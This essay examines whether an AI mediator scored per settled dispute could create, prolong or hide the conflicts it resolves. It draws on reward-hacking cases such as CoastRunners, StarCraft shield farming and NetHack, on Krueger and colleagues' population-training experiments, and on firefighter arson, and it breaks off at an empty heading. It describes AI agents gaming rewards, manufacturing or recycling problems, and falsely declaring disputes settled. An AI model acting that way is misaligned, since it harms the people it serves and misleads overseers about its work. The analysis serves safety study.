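# Could an AI Rewarded for Cooperation Create the Conflicts It Resolves?

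## The task, how success is scored, and three ways it can go wrong

An AI mediator is an AI system whose task is to increase cooperation or settle disputes among other parties. It may advise them, match partners, rule on cases or set a group's incentives. Developers have built such systems for political discussion, legal disputes and arguments over refunds. They need a measure of success to train a mediator and to decide whether to keep it, and the obvious one is the number of disputes it settles.

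Suppose a housing association installs an AI mediator on an estate of 400 flats. Residents message it about noise, parking, bins and pets. It talks to each side, proposes terms, and earns one point for every dispute that both sides mark as settled. In an ordinary month, twenty disputes arise and it settles fifteen, earning fifteen points. Now suppose it also sends a friendly message every Sunday evening asking whether anything next door has been a nuisance. Ten residents who would otherwise have ignored a slammed door say yes, and ten neighbours learn that someone has complained about them. The grievances are small, so nine end in an apology. The month's score rises to twenty-four, but the estate has had ten extra disputes, one of which is still going. If the mediator instead persuades the association to fit door closers, which prevent five disputes a month, its score falls by about four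 points.

This score is an event-based reward, meaning it gives credit each time something happens, in this case a settlement. A state-based reward depends on how things stand, such as how many disputes are open, and would give no credit for the extra ten. Machine learning researchers use the term specification gaming, or reward hacking, for scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The company that runs the mediator, its operator, may have the same incentive if the association pays it by the case. The association is the overseer, which judges whether the mediator is doing its task well, and it mostly sees the tally.

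No one has documented a deployed AI mediator stirring up disputes in this way. The reasons to expect it come from experiments on parts of the mechanism and from human institutions with similar incentives.

### Quarrels as social dilemmas

Many quarrels between neighbours are social dilemmas, in which each party has a reason not to cooperate, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard two-party example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose households A and B share a thin wall, and each chooses between quiet and loud evenings. The numbers below show how good the month is for each household, with A's first.

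| | B is quiet | B is loud |
|---|---|---|
| A is quiet | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is loud | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is quiet, A gets 3 from being quiet and 5 from being loud. If B is loud, A gets 0 from being quiet and 1 from being loud. A does better by being loud either way, and so does B, so both households end up with 1 when both could have had 3. A mediator can help by carrying promises between them, setting a penalty for breaking those promises, or pointing out that they will be living next to each other for years.

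The score counts movements towards cooperation, so the mediator can earn a point only when a pair starts from somewhere worse. Moving a pair from mutual noise to mutual quiet raises their joint total from 2 to 6, which well deserves a point. But the mediator earns nothing for a pair that was quiet all along, though that pair also has a total of 6. If it causes a month of noise between a quiet pair and then brings them back, it earns a point, while the households finish where they started, having lost 4 between them during that month.

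### What developers score real mediators on

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to what a system has just done. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the system acts, the procedure computes the reward, and an update adjusts the system's internal parameters to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Over many rounds, highly rewarded behaviour becomes common and other behaviour dies out. The designers' intentions affect the result only to the extent that the reward reflects them.

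Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, trained a mediator this way. They started from 972 real cases in Chinese mediation books, about a fifth of them community and neighbour disputes, and had language models play the parties. At each turn their agent, ProMediAgent, picks one of eleven strategies, such as perspective-taking or combining law with morality, and a second model words the message. Another language model then answers a multiple-choice question: has the situation worsened, stayed the same, improved, or reached an explicit resolution? The procedure converts the answers into a reward *r* for that turn, and training pushes the agent towards a high value of

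*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

with γ set at 0.999, so that later turns count almost in full. Before this stage, when the agent had only learned to imitate the strategies in the recorded cases, it resolved 77% of test disputes within the limit of twenty turns. Afterwards it resolved 91%.

Every training run starts with a dispute already under way and ends when that dispute does, so ProMediAgent could not earn reward by starting one. It could perhaps have earned more by prolonging the dispute. Rewards are summed over turns, so if "improved" scores above zero, a mediator could collect that score several times before letting the parties finish. The agent evidently did not learn to do this, since its average conversation got shorter, from 11.6 turns to 10.3.

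An earlier and better-known system works on political opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate group statements. A second, the reward model, uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system therefore scores drafts by how strongly it predicts each member will endorse them. It combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the winning draft to the members, who criticise it so that the system can revise it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve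 Democratic Deliberation?*, credit this simulated election, more than any other part of the system, with the statements' high endorsement.

Across 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%, even though the humans could earn a bonus for each statement that won. Agreement within groups (the gap between the shares on each side of a question) rose by about eight percentage points after mediation. It did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions.

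The Habermas Machine does not choose the questions, so it cannot gain from a disagreement it causes. The evidence is mostly against the more natural worry that it could win endorsement with statements that say very little. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the human-written ones, and its revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than their proportional weight. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of where they still differ. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's more basic objection that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of good discourse rather than its goal, so a machine that optimises for consensus may hinder the deliberation it is meant to support.

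Some AI mediators are never trained on a reward for mediating. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) instead instructed OpenAI's GPT-5 to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible, and to step in for reasons such as escalation or deadlock. A human seller argued with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey, and the researchers measured how often disputes ended in a walk-away and how many points the two sides scored together, based on their own stated priorities. Walk-aways ended 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human novice. There were 164 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The human novices, however, earned a bonus only if the parties agreed.

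Success can also be scored more broadly. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, criticise earlier work for treating immediate agreement as the main sign of success. Their facilitator follows a written playbook. A language model revises the playbook based on how a judge model ranks the old version's choices against the new one's. The judge could rank silence above a message, so the facilitator was not penalised for staying silent. In 462 live conversations, it took about 25% fewer turns than the hand-written facilitators of an earlier round, and participants reported less friction. But one of the outcomes Liu and colleagues recorded, the number of messages in open discussion, would also rise during a heated argument.

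Commercial use is at an early stage. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* describes pilots of an AI mediator for withheld deposits, refunds and landlord-tenant disputes, in which a human mediator can read every exchange. Adri, like the research systems, receives disputes that already exist. The mediator on the housing estate has contact with residents before they quarrel, so unlike the others, it has opportunities to start quarrels.

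### Three failures

A manufactured dispute is one that would not have arisen, or would have ended sooner, without the party rewarded for resolving it, whether or not that party intended this. A mediator that sends the Sunday message is manufacturing disputes, and so is one that lets an argument about a parking space run for three weeks and settles it in stages, earning a point for each. On the estate, the warning sign is a number of small, quickly settled complaints that residents first raise soon after hearing from the mediator. A rise in complaints is weak evidence by itself, because people report more when they have somewhere to report to.

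Dependence is a state in which people cooperate less well without the mediator than they would have if they had never had it. Suppose neighbours on an estate that never had a mediator settle five quarrels in ten by themselves, while those on a similar estate with a mediator app settle eight in ten. Then the app goes down for a month. If the residents who used it still settle five in ten, the service was useful and losing it has put them back where they would have been. If they settle only three, they have lost an ability they would otherwise have kept, perhaps the habit of knocking on the door. The observable sign of dependence is this shortfall against the estate without a mediator, not the fall from eight to five. A mediator scored per settlement gains from dependence, because every quarrel that residents can no longer handle becomes a case.

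The third failure, the hidden failure, is an unresolved or badly resolved dispute that does not appear in the record the overseer uses to judge the mediator. One of the simulated cases of Wei and colleagues already provides some direct evidence of this. A woman bitten by a cat wants its owner to pay her medical costs. With ProMediAgent as mediator, the two agree after fourteen turns that he will pay part of the costs. With ChatGPT as mediator, the conversation ends after twelve turns, when the mediator declares that the owner bears the main responsibility and that both have agreed to compromise, although nobody has said who pays what. Both conversations received the full reward of 1.0, but the first scored 3.0 and the second 1.5 on a separate measure of how far each party moves from denying responsibility towards accepting terms.

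Wei and colleagues call this a short-cut resolution and attribute it to models exploiting the reward model. Their example does not quite support that explanation, because the ChatGPT mediator was working from a prompt and had never trained on the reward. It does show that the judge gives full marks to an unfinished settlement, so a mediator trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to stop early. The overall results may reflect something similar. ProMediAgent had the highest settlement rate of the systems compared but scored about 9% below the best on the measure of the parties' movement, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the reward's lack of an explicit signal about that movement.

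Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, counted a simulated mediation as a success only if every party accepted the outcome, and scored satisfaction, consensus and the risk of litigation separately. They report "surface-level consensus" as one of the patterns they found. A party can accept terms and remain unhappy with them, which a count of acceptances would miss. On the estate, a hidden failure would show when two households with a settled case turn up again a few months later, under a different heading or in police or council files.

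### When an incentive becomes behaviour

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines systems whose behaviour changes the inputs they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. A mediator that stirs up easy quarrels likewise changes its own caseload. A score can reward such behaviour without the system ever adopting it, and the paper provides terms for this distinction. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it.

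On the estate, the incentive exists once the score counts settlements and the mediator's messages can affect how many quarrels arise. Whether training reveals it depends on whether a message gets credit for later settlements. If the operator trains the mediator on one quarrel at a time, as Wei and colleagues did, a Sunday message that causes a quarrel on Tuesday gets no credit for the settlement on Thursday, and the incentive stays hidden. If the operator trains it on monthly totals, the message does get credit. The operator can also reward such messages unintentionally, for example by running ten versions on ten estates and, each quarter, copying the two with the most settlements to the other eight. A version that happens to cause quarrels then has an advantage, even though nobody designed it to cause them. In experiments, Krueger and colleagues found that an outer round of selection like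 this can reveal an incentive that the learner inside it had ignored.

Even when an incentive is revealed, the mediator may not act on it. Starting quarrels may be too hard to learn from the available data, or the mediator may learn an easier way to score points instead, such as logging one quarrel about three things as three cases. A peaceful first year on the estate is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a larger model or a longer training run could bring out the behaviour with no change to how it is scored. Hiding an incentive also does not forbid the behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues note, so a mediator with nothing to gain can still start a quarrel through clumsiness.

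The mediator can learn to cause conflict without planning to or representing conflict as a goal. Early in training, its messages vary more or less at random. Sometimes it asks how things are going, and sometimes it asks whether the noise upstairs has stopped. The more pointed question brings in a few extra complaints, which lead to settlements, and the training update makes such questions slightly more frequent. After enough rounds, the mediator asks them every week.

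A language model that knows its target could arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning, without ever being rewarded for a settlement. Suppose its instructions mention forty settlements a month, and with a week to go it has closed twelve. It could easily start asking residents about grievances they have not reported, which would look helpful. This is an inference. The mediator in Hale and Gratch's experiment had no quota and could not look for cases, so its conduct is no evidence either way. The origin of the behaviour matters to an overseer because a model that reasons its way to the Sunday message may leave the argument in its written working, where someone can read it. A habit built up through reward may show only in the pattern of messages and complaints.

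## Learning agents that keep a problem going because solving it pays

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates several kinds of AI accident with a robot that cleans an office. Amodei, Olah and colleagues write that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". It might, for instance, tip over a bin and then sweep up the rubbish. This was a thought experiment, so it shows only that the incentive would be present, not how a trained robot would behave.

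Amodei and colleagues also imagined rewarding the robot when it sees no messes. This state-based reward gives the robot no reason to tip over the bin, but it rewards the robot for switching off its camera, covering the mess with something opaque, or hiding from people who might report a new one. If a housing association scored its mediator on how few disputes were open, the mediator would likewise gain by being hard to reach.

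Something close to the robot's trick has happened in video games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not expect, most of them newly told by the researchers involved. The accounts were chosen because they were surprising, so the collection is good evidence that such behavior happens but does not show how often.

### Games in which an agent could earn the same reward again

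In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with this score as its reward, which the researchers assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after it knocked them over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each one just as it came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

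Dharna and colleagues point out that the reward alone does not explain the boat's behaviour. If the targets had been somewhere else, or the course had no lagoon, the same reward would probably have produced a boat that raced. Anyone checking a scoring rule therefore needs to know whether the events it counts can happen again and how easily, because some, such as disputes between neighbours, can recur with very little effort.

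OpenAI did not report a tested fix, but it suggested having the agent imitate human players, adding a little human feedback, or training the agent on many similar games so that it would learn a common-sense idea of what a race is for. It warned that the last method could carry a wrong lesson from one game into another. DeepMind (2020) adds that intermediate rewards like these targets can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that an agent earns nothing overall from them by going round in a circle.

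StarCraft II is a closer parallel to mediation, because the agents there could have ended the problem but held back. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of small battles from this strategy game. Each agent controls one soldier, and together they have to defeat a team run by the game's built-in AI. By default, the agents earn reward for partial progress as well as for winning. According to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), the team gets one point for every point of health or shield it removes from an enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for victory. The software then rescales the total, which is meant to be at most 20.

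Some enemies have shields that grow back if nobody hits them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. Instead of killing such an enemy when they could, they let its shield recover, shot the shield down again and repeated the cycle.

This earned more reward because the team could score again each time an enemy's shield grew back. Suppose there are five enemies, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Removing all their health and shields earns 750 points, the kills earn 50 and the victory earns 200, for a total of 1,000 before rescaling. When one enemy is left, killing it and winning earns 210 points. Removing its shield again earns 50 each time, so five more rounds earn 250. The team could still win afterwards and collect both, but every extra round adds to the risk that it loses or runs out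 of time.

The benchmark's developers patched the exploit, according to Dharna and colleagues, who do not say how. It seems to have come back. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a battle in which three soldiers that shoot from a distance face five that fight at close range. After brief training, the agents won almost every time. With more training, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers concluded that the agents had apparently learned to keep enemies alive for their shields. The agents had mastered the intended task and then moved away from it, but anyone watching only the reward would have thought they were still improving.

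One repair is to reward the agents only for winning. The benchmark has this option, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes learning from this signal as prohibitively hard in most of the battles. Jakob Foerster also told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments without the extra rewards, the agents learned to exploit a loophole by running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own AI, which is fairly competent, then took over the soldiers and fought for them. The developers closed the loophole by changing how the boundary worked.

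SMAX, a newer benchmark of the same type, still rewards damage by default. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares this default with rewarding only kills and victory, to see how sensitive learning is to the choice of reward. Because an enemy can die only once, the second reward should remove the gain from damaging regrown shields, but the comparison did not test this.

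In the last game, NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon with about fifty levels and bring it back to the surface. Learning agents do this so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game's own score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to camp on the early levels and kill monsters there.

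The organisers' account makes this a less clear example of learning. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues explain that they ranked entries first by number of ascensions and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. Every program had to play both strong and weak types of character, and Hambro and colleagues describe keeping the weak ones near the top of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters, as a strategy of the teams. The three best entries overall were written by hand, and the best entry in the neural-network category used hand-written rules to choose between its skills. At least some of the camping was therefore probably a human response to the scoring rule. The operator of a mediator could likewise write the Sunday message into the mediator's instructions, without any training.

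Camping also had a cost within the game. Many characters starved, probably in part because they could not find enough food without exploring.

As a fix, Hambro and colleagues suggested ranking future entries by the achievements they reach. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, introduced a measure with a similar aim. It uses data from human games to estimate how likely a person would be to win after reaching the agent's deepest dungeon level, and makes a second estimate from the agent's highest experience level. The higher of the two is the agent's progress. Killing one more rat adds nothing unless it raises the agent's experience level, so an agent gains much less by camping. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports this measure because the score can be misleading, but its main NetHack training environment still uses changes in the score as the reward.

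### Letting a problem return and causing one

None of these agents created the thing it was rewarded for removing. The boat's targets reappeared by themselves, the shields regrew under the rules of the game, and the monsters came with the dungeon. The StarCraft agents came closest to creating their own problem, since they had to stop firing for the shields to recover. The cleaning robot would have to make the mess itself by tipping over the bin, which takes time and earns nothing until it has cleaned up.

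This difference affects how easily an agent learns the behaviour. A boat circling in the lagoon collects points the whole time, so trial and error can find the loop quickly. Making a mess earns no reward in itself, so the agent will learn to do it only if training connects it with the later reward. I expect a mediator to start letting disputes return before it starts causing them.

On the estate, a mediator could propose parking agreements that lapse after a month. The same two households would then come back with the same dispute, and the mediator would earn another point for settling it. This would be a manufactured dispute, but an overseer who searched the mediator's messages for provocation would find nothing. The overseer would learn more by checking how often the same households return with the same complaint.

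Dharna and colleagues describe one system, PAIRED, that learned to cause trouble although its job was to set difficult tasks. In this training method, one agent designs levels for two players and earns more reward the further the second player outscores the first. This should lead it to design levels that are hard but possible, which are good practice for the first player. In a test on simulated robots, the designer could make movement harder by changing the resistance of a robot's joints. It appeared to tell the two players apart and applied much stronger forces to the first while making things easy for the second. The researchers never fully established how it recognised them.

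A mediation service could end up with a similar arrangement if one component chose which grievances to pursue, another settled them, and both were scored on settlements. The first component could then raise the score by finding grievances so trivial that the second could hardly fail to settle them.

### The same reward with a different training method

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner will give something up now to face an easier task later. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be good. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions will encounter fewer collisions if it works. The experiments concern cases where the designers want a learner to do its task well but not to make the task easier.

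Two of the experiments are "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should act on any incentive that its training reveals. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner's prediction for one of them is above 0.5, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. If it keeps one prediction just above 0.5, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the other falls to zero. Making one prediction less accurate therefore reduces its total error from 2 to about 1.25.

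Ordinary training almost never leads to this, because it adjusts each prediction based on its error in the current round, which on average pulls the prediction towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best-performing 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the copies' learning speed. A learner whose prediction happens to drift above 0.5 has a lower total error, so the procedure is more likely to copy it. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the bad prediction.

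In the other unit test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, but lowers its reward in the next round by a whole point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set up the training so that the agent should learn to maximize only the current round's reward, and therefore to defect.

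In this test, defection is the desired behaviour and cooperation is the warning sign, because an agent that cooperates accepts a lower reward now to improve the situation it will face next. A mediator does the same if it spends time stirring up complaints now so that it can settle them later.

Agents with ordinary training almost always defected. Agents with population-based training often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. A larger population is more likely to include an unusual agent that invests in its own future, and frequent copying gives that agent's behaviour more chances to spread.

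Part of the explanation is that copying can depend on results over more than one round. But agents also learned to cooperate when the procedure copied them after every round, which this doesn't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the reason is a correlation between an agent's current and previous choices. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is receiving the benefit of its earlier choice, and the procedure credits that benefit to its current one.

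They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced the copying with an outer training loop that maximised total reward over one or more rounds, agents learned to cooperate only if the loop covered more than one round. They also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, without any outer loop, so that only the correlation could produce cooperation. The agents learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but this required a particular starting position and an artificial first memory. Without them, the agents always learned to defect.

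The correlation is a problem for one natural safeguard, in which the housing association could score each week separately so that a message never gets direct credit for settlements in later weeks. A mediator that asks pointed questions this week probably asked them last week as well. Last week's questions produce some of this week's settlements, which would then count in favour of this week's questions.

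The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. As a side effect, the recommender's choice increases that type of user's interest in the topic and makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, in which they chose which recommenders to copy by how accurately each predicted clicks.

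Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Typically, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps. Some of this would happen with any recommender, because the researchers built both effects into the simulation. But among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Apparently only fairly competent recommenders could take advantage of their effect on the audience. The results also depended on the simulation's settings, including that users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

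In each of these three experiments, the researchers kept the same measure of success and changed only the training method, which was enough to change what the learners did. The measures were prediction error, the reward in the table, and accuracy on the news site. Krueger and colleagues conclude that performance metrics are "incomplete specifications", because they specify the ends but not the means, which depend partly on the choice of learning algorithm. To tell whether a mediator has learned to cause disputes, an overseer therefore needs to know how the operator trained it and chose between versions, as well as its score.

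The researchers also tested a possible remedy, which they call context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to another copy after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates still gives up some reward, but the next agent to arrive gets the benefit. Cooperating therefore helps a competitor, so the procedure is less likely to copy the agent that cooperated.

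Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. It worked less well with ten agents and copying after every round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It failed on the simulated news site, where it made no significant difference to how much population-based training changed the audience. Without population-based training, its main effect there was to make learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for the news site because the copies of the site become different, so the best recommendation in one may be poor in another.

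An operator with several estates could try the same thing by moving each version of its mediator to a different estate every week. A version that stirred up quarrels would then leave them for its successor to settle. But real estates differ from one another, as the copies of the news site came to do, so this may not work. Rotation also affects only the competition between versions. If the operator charges by the case, it earns more from each extra quarrel, whichever version settles it.

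### What carries over to language-model agents

Game-playing agents get enough practice to discover strategies by accident. The StarCraft agents in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained for about 300 million steps in their final evaluation, whereas the mediator on the estate sees twenty disputes in an ordinary month. If it learned only from live cases, it would have far fewer chances to find a way to earn reward by keeping disputes going. But developers can simulate disputes in large numbers, as Wei and colleagues did, and a language model's training text already includes a great deal about how people start quarrels.

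An AI mediator has also been trained on a great deal of text about what people want from a mediator, which might keep it from exploiting its score. The evidence on whether such knowledge helps is mixed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned the building game Minecraft from a huge collection of videos of people playing, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. It discovered that clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment made the item appear without being crafted. The reward counted this as success, although the item was unusable and the agent could not go on to make better tools.

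A version that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games did not get stuck this way. The researchers hypothesize that it had a stronger habit of making basic tools properly, which led to larger rewards than the glitch could provide. If they are right, good examples help most when doing the job properly also earns more reward in the end. A mediator that earns one point per settlement does not meet that condition, because it has no larger reward to gain once the neighbours are at peace.

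Knowledge can also make an agent better at finding loopholes. In another case that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers guided a learning agent in NetHack using a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so the monsters around it kept changing appearance. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the software registered a success. Earlier learning methods had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored better.

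Language-model systems also undergo selection between versions. Developers often compare prompts or settings and keep the ones that score best, which resembles the copying step in population-based training even if nobody changes the model itself. When Liu and colleagues revised their facilitator's playbook, their judge compared individual choices. This makes a message less likely to get credit for trouble it had caused earlier, a protection that selection on monthly totals lacks.

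Developers designed one recent coding system to create the problems it solves. In *Self-Play SWE-RL*, a training method from late 2025, a single language model learns both to insert bugs into software and to repair them. The bugs become more complex over time, and the method needs no human-written bug reports or tests. The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software.

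This is a sensible way to produce practice material, and the model works in sandboxes, where the bugs do no harm. The method shows that one model can acquire both skills the cleaning robot would need, but it is not evidence that a coding agent would break working software without being asked. Coding agents that cheat on tests are a separate problem, because they hide a fault rather than profit from repairing it.

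A company could accidentally combine the skills of creating and solving problems in one agent. Suppose it uses an agent both to write new code and to fix bugs, tries several versions of the agent, and each quarter keeps the version that fixed the most bugs. A version that writes slightly careless code will have more bugs to fix, and if the bugs are easy, it will fix nearly all of them. The company would be selecting for carelessness, even if no version inserted a bug on purpose.

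## Firefighters who set fires

A firefighter who lights a fire and then helps to put it out is like the cleaning robot that tips over a bin. In *Why Do Some Firefighters Start Fires?* (2013), Todd Frankel traces the crime back to at least the 1830s, when a farm labourer and part-time firefighter was executed for a series of fires. Fires can bring any firefighter excitement, admiration and sometimes pay, so everyone in the profession has an incentive to start them. The record gives some idea of how many act on it and how they are caught.

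### How many do it

In *Firefighter Arson*, the US National Volunteer Fire Council (NVFC) infers from media reports that there are probably over 100 arrests of firefighters for arson a year. The US has more than a million firefighters, so the rate is about one arrest per 10,000 firefighters a year.

The true rate could be quite different, because nobody keeps a national count. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003) explains that none of the three national systems that record arson identifies fires set by firefighters. A count based on media reports leaves out firefighters who were never caught, as well as arrests that no newspaper covered. Daniel Hebert, a former federal agent who investigated many of these cases, told Frankel: "We don't know about most of them." Some departments quietly push out a member they suspect. Arrest counts can also be too high, because some of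 the people police arrest will be innocent.

Local figures vary widely. South Carolina's Forestry Commission, which began looking into the problem in 1993, reported 47 cases for 1994, nearly half of what the NVFC infers for the whole country. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Firefighter arson* (2005) describes a police operation in New South Wales that investigated about 1,500 suspicious fires from 2001 to 2004. Of the 50 people charged, 11 were volunteer firefighters from a rural fire service with 69,000 members. About one member in 6,000 was charged over the whole period, or one in 25,000 a year.

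But those 11 made up 22% of the people charged. A very small fraction of firefighters can account for a noticeable share of the arson that police solve, partly because one offender may light many fires. Similarly, a housing association could find that only a few of its mediators stir up disputes, but that those few cause a good part of its caseload.

### Excitement, recognition and pay

The Australian Institute of Criminology finds that firefighters who turn to arson usually want excitement or attention, and that only "a few" want overtime or a payment for each fire. An FBI study of 25 cases, summarised by the U.S. Fire Administration, also found that excitement was the main motive, especially among young firefighters keen to use their training. Matthew Hinds-Aldrich, lead author of the NVFC's report on the problem, told Frankel that boredom plays a part. Rural volunteers train for hundreds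 of hours and then have very few fires to fight.

Pay matters more in wildland firefighting, where many jobs are temporary. The U.S. Fire Administration describes a former Forest Service worker in Oregon who wanted overtime, and James King, a seasonal firefighter in California, who admitted lighting one fire for "a little extra pay". King allegedly lit another to see how fast it would spread, so even one person's fires can have different motives.

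Firefighters rarely set fires for pay, but this weakens the comparison with an AI mediator less than it might seem to, because they also get excitement and admiration only when something burns. Replacing call-out pay with a salary would not remove those rewards. An AI mediator may not want admiration, but training on users' approval could have a similar effect if residents rate it most warmly just after it has ended a quarrel.

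### Leonard Gregg's two fires

In 2002 Leonard Gregg was a part-time firefighter for the US Bureau of Indian Affairs, living on the Fort Apache reservation in Arizona, where unemployment was about 60%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Hard Life but Good Job, Then Arrest*, firefighting was the best job he had ever had. It paid $8 an hour, and the crews marched in tribal parades as local heroes, but he had work only when there was a fire.

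On 18 June Gregg lit a fire near his home town. Crews put it out after about an acre had burned, and nobody called him to fight it, so he lit another. This time he was among the first called. The Associated Press' *Ex-Firefighter Gets 10 Years in Arizona Blaze* (2004) reports that the prosecutor argued at his sentencing that Gregg realised the second fire had to be bigger to need more firefighters. Before anyone had reported a fire, he told a woman that he had to hurry home for a fire call, according to the court complaint described in the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona Firefighter Held in Setting Blaze*.

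In a sworn affidavit quoted by the news outlet ICT, an investigator said that Gregg had expected about a day's work. A ten-hour day on the fire line would have earned him $80. But the fire merged with one that a lost hiker had lit as a signal, and together they burned 469,000 acres, destroyed hundreds of homes and forced 30,000 people to leave. Gregg pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison and ordered to pay $27 million in restitution.

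Pay may not have been his only reason. The Associated Press' *Firefighter Pleads Guilty in Ariz. Blaze* (2003) reports that he also spoke of rage over his parents' alcoholism, and that his lawyer had earlier argued he was unfit to stand trial because of fetal alcohol syndrome.

Gregg's second fire shows a risk of one obvious fix to the mediator's scoring. A housing association tired of trivial complaints might give points only for serious disputes, such as those that reach a formal complaint. The Sunday message about slammed doors would then earn no points by itself. But the mediator would gain by letting a small quarrel grow until it counted, and it could misjudge how far the quarrel would spread, as Gregg did with the fire.

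### False alarms in Sicily

Volunteers at a fire station in the Sicilian province of Ragusa allegedly created work for themselves. They were paid only for call-outs, about 10 euros an hour according to BBC News' *Sicily fire crew 'caused fires for cash'* (2017). The Italian state police, the Polizia di Stato, accused 15 of them, all on the same shift, of defrauding the state, and accused some of arson as well, in *Operazione "Efesto"* (2017). That shift had made 120 call-outs, while another had made 40.

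According to the police, members of the shift sometimes set fire to bins and land. They also phoned in false alarms themselves, or asked friends and relatives to do it. They favoured reports of stray animals, because the crew did not have to account for any water and nobody could prove that the animal had not wandered off. The police add that nearly all the suspects admitted their part under questioning, but this account of the investigation was published before any trial.

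An AI mediator could raise its count of settlements in the same way, without a real quarrel. It might open a case because a resident "seemed unhappy" with a neighbour, then ask both of them to confirm that all is well. If they tick the box just to dismiss the message, the association records another settlement. The association could probably detect this by asking the two households whether they had ever been in dispute.

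People who do not fight fires can also have an incentive to set them. James Pharr, who teaches about fires and explosions at Eastern Kentucky University, told Frankel about a contract firefighter who was paid only when called out, and whose mother was setting the fires. Similarly, the operator of an AI mediator has an incentive to create conflicts if it charges by the case.

### Would fixed pay help?

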